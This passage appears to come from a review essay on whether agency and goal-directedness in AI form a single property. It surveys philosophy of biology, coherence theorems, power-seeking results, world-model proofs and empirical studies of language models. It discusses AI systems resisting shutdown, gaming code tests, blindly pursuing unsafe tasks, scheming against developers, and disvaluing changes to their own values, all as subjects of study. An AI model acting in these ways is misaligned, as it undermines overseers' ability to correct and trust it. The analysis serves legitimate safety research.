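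Behaviour that looks planned may not involve a representation of the goal. Portia spiders scan the ground before a hunt and take detours that hide their prey from view, as if they had worked out a route. Researchers found in experiments that the spiders follow a simple rule at each moment, based on the horizontal lines they can see. Like a lookup table that plays perfect tic-tac-toe, the spider appears to plan, but its mechanism does not support that impression.

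### Three kinds of claim about goals

Part of the trouble is that biologists attribute goals for different reasons. Okasha separates three contexts, and comes to a different conclusion about each.

| What biologists are describing | Example | Okasha's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Processes in organisms that reach an endpoint despite disturbances | A body keeping its temperature steady | These may not share any objective property |
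| Behaviour that comes from an animal's mental representation of a goal | A scrub jay that delays hiding its food while other birds are watching | Probably real in some animals, though people also see it where it is absent |
| Evolved organisms as agents trying to maximise their fitness | A worker honeybee eating the eggs of other workers | Usually a metaphor, but a useful one |

An insect that flies towards a light is goal-directed by the standard in the first row but not by the one in the second. Two biologists who agree on everything the insect does could therefore disagree about whether it is goal-directed.

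Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that the processes in the first row form a natural kind. Biologists seldom use "goal-directed" as a technical term, although psychologists and neuroscientists do. The processes also work in very different ways, so knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. And from a young age, people tend to see purposes even where there are none, so the processes might have nothing in common except that we see purposes in them.

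Treating an organism as an agent that maximises its fitness requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose: its traits must mostly serve one overall goal. An ant infected with a liver fluke forages normally by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite, which must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served its own survival would misunderstand its behaviour. Ngo's trait of internal unity is similar, and the ant shows that a system can lack it while each part of its behaviour remains well organised.

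### Requirements for an agent

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed the definition of agency that Abel and colleagues later adapted for their argument about reference frames. Under this definition, an agent must have a boundary with its surroundings (individuality). It must also be the source of some of what crosses that boundary (interactional asymmetry), which rules out a leaf in the wind. Finally, it must follow a norm, so that its activity can go well or badly (normativity), which rules out a planet in orbit. Defenders of the definition could reply to Abel and colleagues that a living thing's boundary is less arbitrary than a thermostat's. A bacterium, for example, builds and repairs its own membrane.

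The requirement of normativity rules out treating a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to settle, as the marble settles at the bottom of its bowl. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that if a goal were just wherever a system ends up, no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

They require a goal to shape an action from start to finish. The system must begin the action in relation to the goal, adjust to obstacles, and respond to the outcome. If it succeeds, it moves on to something else. If it fails, it tries again in a way that is sensitive to the failure, or gives up and turns to another goal. Someone who compulsively rechecks a locked door does not meet this condition. A robot that halts when it has finished may not meet it either, since it may only have followed a list of instructions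 without responding to its success.

For Barandiaran and Rama, success and failure matter to an organism because it has to maintain itself, including the web of habits that makes up its way of life. This plausibly explains where an animal's norms come from, but it makes the definition less useful for AI risk. A system that plans well could resist shutdown so that it could finish a task, even if it had no habits to preserve and nothing at stake.

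### Fields and mistakes

In a recent theory from biology, Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock propose that goal-directed systems are guided by a larger field that surrounds them. An animal's ecological field, for example, might contain food, predators and competitors. This offers a simple explanation of plasticity and persistence, since a surrounding field can guide an animal from many starting points and is still there after something knocks it off course. But gravity also surrounds a marble, and Tugby notes that Babcock finds goal-directedness throughout the non-living world, so the theory may include cases that Nagel added a condition to exclude.

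Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, object that organisms respond to markers, the signs of things in their surroundings, rather than to the things themselves. The worm *C. elegans* uses smell to find the bacteria it eats. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, so the worm approaches them and risks infection. After a bad experience, it can learn to avoid the smell. The bacteria have not changed, so the field cannot explain why the worm behaves differently.

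Hill and colleagues argue that the common feature of goal-directed activities is that they can go wrong. Blood clotting, for example, responds to injury indirectly. Damage to a blood vessel exposes collagen, a protein in its wall, and a short sequence of amino acids in the collagen activates the cells that form a clot. The same sequence can be exposed on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Similarly, an animal stops eating partly because its stomach is full. If it kept eating until the food reached its tissues, it would eat for hours too long.

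This allows Hill and colleagues to answer an old objection to Nagel. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system persistently attacks the body's own cells, so a definition based on persistence seems to imply that its goal is to destroy the body. They reply that its goal is still to destroy infections, and that it attacks the body by mistake because the markers on some of the body's cells are indistinguishable from those of an infection.

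But we can call the attack a mistake only if we already know what the immune system is supposed to do. For organisms, Hill and colleagues rely on goals that plainly serve survival, such as fighting infection and getting enough food. An AI system may have no comparable starting point. Suppose engineers train a program to write correct code, and it learns to produce code that passes their tests but does not work. We cannot use the capacity for error to decide whether the program is pursuing correct code and making a mistake, as when blood clots without an injury, or pursuing passed tests and making no mistake.

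### Whether the search could still succeed

Hill and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Max Dresow and Alan Love which found no consensus on what "goal-directedness" means in biology. This favours Ngo, but how strongly depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose someone starts with even odds that goal-directedness has a definable core, and thinks that, even if it does, there was a 50% chance that nobody would have found it by now. If there is no core, failure was certain. Her probability for a core should then fall to

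(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

If she thinks there was an 80% chance of missing a core, her confidence that one exists falls only to about 44%. There is some reason to prefer this higher estimate of 80%, because philosophers have not searched steadily for eighty years. Okasha observes that philosophers of biology now pay relatively little attention to goal-directedness and concentrate instead on the functions of traits.

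The comparison with dispositions also weakens the argument that goal-directedness is a cluster of traits because attempts to define it have failed. Defining a live wire as one that would carry current if a conductor touched it fails, because a machine could cut the power at the instant of contact, and the wire would still have been live beforehand. Philosophers have spent decades repairing such definitions and finding new counterexamples, much as they did with the cat, but nobody concludes that "live" is a vague cluster of traits. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may likewise be a real property, a power of certain complex systems that explains what they would do but cannot be defined in terms of what they would do. On this view, goal-directedness could be a single property even though every attempt to reduce it to behaviour fails. This would be of little help to an engineer, who would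 still need a way to detect it.

Those who think goal-directedness is one fundamental property can add that people often used an idea, such as computability, long before anyone formalised it. They can also point out that the proposed conditions for goal-directedness have improved. Requiring plasticity excluded the stone, requiring persistence excluded the toy train, and tests that change the effects of an action can distinguish the mouse from the cream as a goal. These are real advances, but the mathematicians who defined computability largely agreed about which functions a person could calculate, so they could tell when a definition was too narrow. People who study goal-directedness still disagree about thermostats, insects and even marbles. The newest theories do not seem to be converging either, since they differ on whether its source is a surrounding field, an inner representation or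 an organism's need to maintain itself.

The record of earlier attempts is therefore stronger evidence against a definition that covers everything from thermostats to people than against a narrower definition, such as one that requires a system to adapt when its actions stop producing what it wants. Research on rats and research on AI have led to similar tests for the narrower definition.

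## Whether theorems show that the traits must come together

Even if nobody can define agency, its traits might be impossible to separate. A tiger's stripes and diet go together because tigers share ancestors, but the traits of agency could go together for a mathematical reason. Perhaps no system can be very good at getting results unless it has consistent preferences, knows how its surroundings work and protects its own existence. Competence would then tie these traits together, and no change in training could remove the limit this would put on Ngo's plan to train away dangerous traits while keeping useful ones.

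Several theorems seem to support the idea that the traits must come together. Each applies only to systems that meet certain conditions, so we need to ask whether competence alone is enough to meet them.

### Consistent preferences and money pumps

The oldest of these arguments concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, such as a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of nothing. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied agents whose preferences meet four conditions:

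- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

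They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* for which

X is at least as good as Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)].

We can find the numbers by offering the agent gambles. Suppose a robot likes coffee best, then tea, then nothing. We can set u(coffee) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0. If the robot is indifferent between tea for certain and a 70% chance of coffee, then u(tea) = 0.7. It should then prefer tea to a 60% chance of coffee and value an even chance of coffee or tea at 0.85.

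The theorem gives no reason to expect a capable system to meet the conditions. To argue that it will, people use money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an inconsistent agent worse off, like the circular trips in Omohundro's example. Suppose a traveller prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and will pay $50 each time to move to the city she prefers. After three trips she is back in San Francisco with $150 less, and her preferences still lead her to make the same trips again.

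Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this kind of example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The argument shows only that she can avoid paying to go in circles if she ranks the cities consistently, not which city she should like best. Yudkowsky expected strong optimisation to remove any inconsistency that humans could easily predict. If the same reasoning supports all four conditions, sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. Many writers then infer that such systems will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being switched off.

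### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the first condition, completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make it prefer that pot. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

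Beard gives a similar example, drawing on Parfit. Someone might have no preference between succeeding as a writer and succeeding as a lawyer, although in either career she would rather do well than badly. Suppose she has a writing job that pays $50,000 (A). She has no preference between this and a law job (B), or between the law job and the same writing job at $49,000 (A−). She does prefer A to A−. This appears to make her exploitable:

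1. She has A, and someone offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A, so she may accept.
2. She now has B, and someone offers her A−. She doesn't prefer B, so she may accept this too.
3. She ends up with A−, which is her original job with $1,000 less pay.

Her preferences allow each trade but don't require either. She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. At the second step she has turned down A, and she likes A− less than A, so she refuses and keeps the law job. She has not acted against any preference and never had to rank law against writing.

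Thornley proves that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades people will offer, and it can predict its own later choices. The second assumption matters because if the law firm closed unexpectedly and left her with only A− or unemployment, she would have to break her rule, since both are worse than the job she gave up. But Thornley would blame such a loss on her lack of information, not on her preferences.

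The problem also affects the other conditions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four in 2022, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Thornley also checked the theorems that writers on AI risk tend to cite. Some don't mention exploitation. Others concern an agent's degrees of belief and place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that certain agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated policies (policies that another policy sometimes beats and always at least matches), but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

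One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought Thornley needed a more compelling argument against completeness and against other ways of establishing the conclusion. But the original argument was that competence rules out preferential gaps, and one competent policy that keeps them is enough to defeat it. The objection would be fair if Thornley were claiming that advanced AI will have such gaps.

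Beard considers the objection that the policy is a utility function under another name. The writer's choice between B and A− depends on what she turned down earlier, and some function of her whole history will fit that behaviour. But some function fits nearly any behaviour, as the triviality problem showed. The threat of exploitation doesn't force her to rank law and writing on a single scale, as it would have to for the objection to succeed.

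This doesn't make her less of an agent in the ordinary sense, because she can still plan a career and pursue it for decades. An agent can therefore have goals without having coherent preferences, and an AI system with gaps in its preferences could still be dangerous.

### Which outcomes count

Even complete preferences constrain behaviour only if we limit what an agent can care about, as Ngo argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem is about an agent's preferences between hypothetical options at one moment, while the argument about AI is about what a system actually does over time. To connect them, we have to decide what counts as an outcome.

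If an outcome is the entire history of the world, the traveller who pays $150 to go in a circle may prefer histories in which she does that, so no series of choices could show that she is inconsistent. Her trip does look inconsistent if an outcome is the state of the world at one instant, because she has paid to return to where she was. Ngo found three difficulties with the second definition.

First, no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, although Ngo accepted that a sufficiently intelligent AI probably would. Second, defining utility only over the state of the world at one time excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose a writer wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in the final year may contain no record of whether this happened, so her goal has to concern the whole history. Third, nobody returns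 to exactly the same state. A traveller who finishes a round trip is slightly older, remembers the trip, and may have a sunburn. People normally ignore these differences, but the theorem doesn't require an AI to do so.

Ngo concluded that the claim about advanced AI is substantial only if we describe outcomes by the features people consider important and exclude goals that extend over time. The usual arguments for consistency give no reason to expect an AI to care only about outcomes described this way. He recommended replacing formal coherence with Shah's less precise idea of goal-directedness. He later lost confidence in his two ways of defining an outcome, but stood by the general argument.

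Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that the loophole is smaller if the same preferences have to explain what a system would do in many different environments. If the traveller stops going in circles as soon as the fares rise to $60, she probably doesn't value the circle very much. Comparing behaviour across environments in this way is close to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, and it can reveal a great deal about a particular system. But an observer has to examine the system to learn these things, and could not have deduced them from its competence.

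Grace defends a weaker claim, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that already cares about something, and wastes some of it through inconsistency, has a reason to reform itself. This argument is plausible for a system that wants money and keeps losing $150 at a time, but it doesn't apply to the broken thermostat, which doesn't care about anything it could waste. The force therefore acts on systems that already have fairly ordinary goals, and may make those goals more consistent.

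### Power and the number of options

The next results concern instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments most goals favour keeping options open. Shah, who had criticised the coherence argument, co-wrote the paper.

Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off or stay on. If it stays on, it can go to the kitchen or the library. Wherever it ends up, it remains there forever.

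```
Start ──> Off
  │
  └─────> On ──> Kitchen
           │
           └───> Library
```

A reward function gives each state a number. Suppose the robot has a very long future, so that only its final state matters, and that the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one of the six possible orders.

| Off | Kitchen | Library | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
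| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, although nothing in the setup gives the robot a wish to survive. With nine rooms, it would be best in 90% of cases. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for environments that may involve chance. For any reward function, they consider every way of rearranging its values among the states. At least as many rearrangements favour ending up somewhere other than a given final state as favour ending up in it. They conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. They make the same point about Pac-Man, who can reach thousands of futures by staying alive but only one by being caught.

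They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V\* is the greatest total reward the agent can expect from that state on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight each step gets relative to the one before, and E averages over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the robot's power after it is switched off is 1/2, because it can expect only an average reward. Its power at "On" is 2/3, because it can choose the better of two rooms.

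The robot also has to plan far enough ahead. If γ is 0, only the next state's reward counts, so "Off" and "On" are equally likely to be the better choice. In Ngo's terms, the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from consequentialism and scale together.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to nearly optimal policies. A more serious limitation is that "most" counts all rearrangements equally, whereas engineers don't choose reward functions at random. If they train the robot to value being off when someone presses the switch, they aim for one of the exceptions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. The result shows that avoiding shutdown is a common consequence of long-term goals,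 but not how likely engineers are to produce a system with such goals.

### How weak the effect may be

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to find out which choices a rational agent would tend to make if its desires were random. The agent assigns a value to every way the world could turn out. These values are independent of one another, and each has the same expected value.

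If such an agent faces a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one could lead to a thousand different worlds and the other to only one. The robot in the diagram is more likely to stay on because staying on gives it a second choice. If chance decided which room it went to, staying on and switching off would each be better half the time.

With three or more actions, a bias appears even without later choices. Suppose one action leads to a known world, while each of the other two is a coin toss between two worlds. The value of each coin-toss action is the average of two random numbers, so it is less often extreme. The certain action is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. If the values follow a normal distribution, it is the best about 37% of the time, compared with about 32% for each of the others. The agent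 thus has a small bias towards leaving less to chance.

Gallow also found a bias towards preserving one's desires and another towards choices that allow more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. Small biases might still add up over the long series of choices that real agents make, but the size of the total would depend on the environment.

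Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias towards preserving desires. They argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. Suppose a robot wants to win chess games and at noon switches to wanting to win at checkers. After noon it has no chess goal to neglect. But if at 11:59 it wanted to win chess games that evening, changing its goal defeated a purpose it still had at that moment. Whether their argument succeeds therefore seems to depend on whether rationality requires an agent to consider its present goals when it chooses its future ones.

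Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* addresses the more basic question of what it means to say that resources "promote" most goals. Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts of promotion support the dangerous form of instrumental convergence. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Buying a second coffee machine makes coffee more likely than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than repairing the first one would. An agent that takes the best available action will therefore leave many useful resources alone.

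### What an agent must know about its world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about knowledge instead of preferences. They show that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot learn to achieve many different goals without learning how its environment works.

The environment must have a finite number of states, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the rules must stay the same over time. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. Someone gives it a goal, which may consist of several steps in order or a choice between such sequences. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability *q*, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)*q*, where δ is its failure rate.

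The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, but an experimenter doesn't know this. She gives a perfect agent two ways to succeed: press a red button and then have the door open on at most *k* of the next 10 attempts, or press a green button and then have it open on more than *k*. For *k* = 6, green has a 65% chance of success, so the agent presses green. For *k* = 7, red has a 62% chance, so it presses red. The experimenter sees the agent switch at 7 and infers that the door opens about 70% of the time. She learned this only from the agent's button presses, so its policy must contain the information.

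By asking enough questions of this sort, she can estimate the probability P of moving from any state to any other after any action. This set of probabilities is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. They prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a door that opens 70% of the time, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of depth 101 gives an estimate within 0.07 of the true probability. At depth 10,001, the same failure rate gives an estimate within 0.007. At depth 101 with a 90% failure rate, the error could be as large as 0.2. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the error with a 10% failure rate at depth 101 could be nearly five times the true probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

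Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell at roughly the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Looking ahead is again essential. They also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals about its next state without its policy revealing anything useful about these probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is.

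*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and can't see everything, and requires competence at far fewer goals. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half. In the door example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose a button succeeds half the time whatever *k* is, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door.

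The theorem is strong evidence that broad competence over many steps requires knowledge of the world. But as Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan. An enormous lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions without planning. The agent also doesn't need goals of its own, since the experimenter supplies them. It doesn't need a concept of itself either, because its model of the world covers the effects of its actions and may leave out the computer that chooses them.

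### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, offers an informal argument that would link competence to goals more directly. He says that an AI wants an outcome, in this behavioural sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

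Soares argues that long tasks in the real world involve surprises that nobody can plan for. To complete them, a system has to notice problems, work around them and return to its task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. A system that can't recover finishes about 37% of the time, while one that recovers from nine problems in ten finishes about 90% of the time. Training that rewards finished tasks will therefore tend to favour systems that keep steering towards the result.

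Soares describes his point as almost tautological, which is both a strength and a weakness. His definition of wanting is close to the plasticity and persistence that philosophers proposed decades ago. If wanting only means reaching an outcome despite obstacles, a system that succeeds at long and unpredictable tasks wants something almost by definition.

Critics replied that wanting in this sense need not be dangerous. Suppose someone repeatedly asks a language model for the best next step towards building a bridge, given everything that has gone wrong so far, and connects its answers to machinery. The combined system wants a bridge in Soares's sense, but the model may have no aim beyond answering each question, and the user can later ask it for a tunnel instead. The critics also doubted that every hard task requires recovering from surprises, since design work may involve few.

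Defenders answered that a system that wants whatever its user asks for still wants something, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. That seems right, though it limits what the argument can show. Competence at long tasks may well bring persistence and flexibility, but it doesn't follow that the system will keep the same goal after the task ends, care about the distant future, or resist a change of instructions.

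### Which traits the results connect

Consequentialism appears in most rows of the table below because most of these results assume that the system already chooses actions for their outcomes. This somewhat supports the idea that one trait helps make the others occur together. But none of the results shows that competence alone produces all six traits.

| Ngo's trait | Result | What it ties the trait to | Main assumption |
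|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None directly. The policies of Turner and colleagues avoid shutdown, but the theorem doesn't require a model of the self | No other trait | The environment includes an "off" state |
| Planning | Richens and colleagues on world models | Flexibility across goals, since both can draw on the same knowledge of the world | A finite, unchanging environment and a limited failure rate on goals with many steps |
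| Consequentialism | Money pumps | Internal unity, in the limited sense that the system's choices don't undo one another | Complete preferences, and outcomes that people would recognise as important |
| Scale | Turner and colleagues on power | Consequentialism, since the two together favour keeping options open | Optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, with all rearrangements of rewards counted equally |
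| Internal unity | Gallow on preserving desires | Consequentialism, since agents that choose by outcomes have a bias towards keeping the same desires | Random desires, and a duty to consider present goals when choosing future ones |
| Flexibility | Soares on long tasks | Consequentialism, judged only by behaviour | Tasks with obstacles that nobody can foresee |

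## Whether the traits come together in actual AI systems, and can be separated

Researchers can also look for a connection between the traits of agency in existing AI systems, since the theorems do not show that competence brings them all together. If agency is a single property, different measures of it should rise and fall together from one model to the next. If it is a loose cluster, models should often score high on one measure and low on another. If the traits cluster because of a common cause, as a tiger's traits do, the measures should usually agree, with some exceptions.

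Agreement between two measures of goal-directedness would not by itself show that they track a single property. Newer and larger models do better at most things, so two scores could rise together just because both depend on general ability. A good test of goal-directedness therefore has to separate what a system can do from how fully it uses its abilities to reach a goal.

### Effort and ability

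Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to make this separation. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it, and measure it by

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π\*] − E[R_π₀]).

Here R is the score on a task, π is what the model actually does, and π₀ acts at random. The maximum covers every policy π\* with the same relevant abilities as the model.

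In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, chosen from a set with heights between 5 and 10 cm. If there are four blocks to choose from, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. A second model measures so badly that its best effort would average 16 cm. If its towers do average 16 cm, it scores 1, although they are shorter than the first model's.

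Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. They first asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. Each reading from the measuring tool had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so the model could improve its estimate by measuring again. They then ran 10,000 simulations to estimate how tall the model's towers would be if it measured just as carefully during the larger task.

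Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Five blocks can be divided into two towers in 15 ways. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers, while one in five of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

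Most of the models did less than they could. All of them took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built its towers without doing so. Two of its readings differed by 0.12 cm, much less than the error of about 1 cm that is common in single readings of blocks that size. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when given a design, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the design.

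The models ranked in roughly the same order for effort on all four tasks. With a few exceptions, that order also held when Everitt and colleagues looked at how readily the models rebuilt a fallen tower and how many measurements they took. The order for raw performance was different. This is good evidence that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model and not just another name for ability. But all the tests used the same simple world of blocks, and none tested whether a model understood its own situation or cared about the distant future. So the results fit the view that effort is one trait in a cluster as well as the view that it is the whole of agency. Everitt and colleagues thought that establishing the measure would take hundreds of tasks in many domains.

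A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Companies may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which discourages repeated measurement. Similarly, if a carpenter hurries so that she can collect her children, a test that scores only the quality of her shelves would miss that goal.

A forum post about the study, *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), objects that the test is already too easy. The post gives scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4, which leaves little room to compare later models. It also suggests that scheming against developers would require a different kind of goal-directedness, more closely tied to reasoning about useful means.

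Rajcic and Søgaard accept that correcting for ability could in theory deal with some of their counterexamples, such as the mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. The mouse's best possible result is the same as its result from moving at random, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined. That seems better than a score of 0, since the case gives no evidence about whether the mouse is goal-directed.

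A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tests a model's behaviour and examines its internal representations. It compares an agent's route across a grid with the best possible policy. The agent's performance depended on how hard the grid was, but held up when the experimenters changed the grid without making it harder, which is evidence of flexibility. However, this comparison again mixes ability and effort, because an agent may take a long route through carelessness or because it cannot find a shorter one.

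### Persistence without judgement

An agent can fall short by making too little effort, and the opposite fault seems to be pressing on regardless. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether agents that operate a computer for a user show "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a task whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. The agents showed this tendency in 80.8% of cases on average.

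The study scored what an agent set out to do separately from what it completed. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, completed the undesirable action in only 21.1% and 17.7% of cases, which the paper attributes to lack of ability. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rates of blind pursuit, at 65.5% and 63.3%, but completed the action more often than the small models, in 35.5% and 38.9% of cases.

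An earlier Claude model, 3.7 Sonnet, was among the most goal-directed in the block tasks. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks are different, but the two measures could plausibly diverge. A system that puts real effort into a task checks its information before it acts, which would lead it both to measure a block several times and to notice that a user's request made no sense. A system without that habit could score low for effort and high for blind pursuit, and it would be unclear which score to use in judging whether it was "more agentic".

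Choosing a goal may also be different from pursuing one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people and five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose what to work on. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found a single solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. A company's AI system could therefore persistently pursue the goals staff set but be a poor substitute for staff in choosing those goals.

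### Consistent preferences

The best-known evidence that the traits rise together comes from preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome *x* has an average value μ(x) and a random variation σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

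P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

Larger models' answers fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the traveller's preferences among three cities, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

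Several other traits increased with this consistency. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, and tended to value a state more if it made a good outcome likely. They also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own values had changed. A single property would produce this pattern, but so would a common cause such as general ability. However, larger models' preference for outcomes that gave them power without coercion was only about as strong as smaller models', and they were more strongly opposed to coercive power. Stated preferences are weak evidence about what a system would do, but these don't support the argument that greater consistency brings a desire for power.

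The method has drawn several criticisms. Mazeika and colleagues allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so a model with a preferential gap, like the person who can't rank the Fabergé egg against her wedding album, could not express it. They took decisive answers as a sign that preferences were becoming complete, but a model may just tend to pick one option when it has to answer. One could test for gaps by slightly improving one option, as in Thornley's example of the extra dollar.

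*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that researchers can learn a model's priorities only if it has to make trade-offs, but that forcing it to pick one of two answers makes the results highly sensitive to wording. The paper gives models a wider range of answers to choose from. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised similar doubts about surveys of models' cultural values. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, and whether a model's values on a few issues predict its values on others, and found serious problems with the surveys.

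Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had models choose between two outcomes during ordinary writing tasks, such as a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million choices by five models, the broad order of preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one good for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had estimated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. A 2.47-fold change would lower the 10 to about 4 or raise it to about 25.

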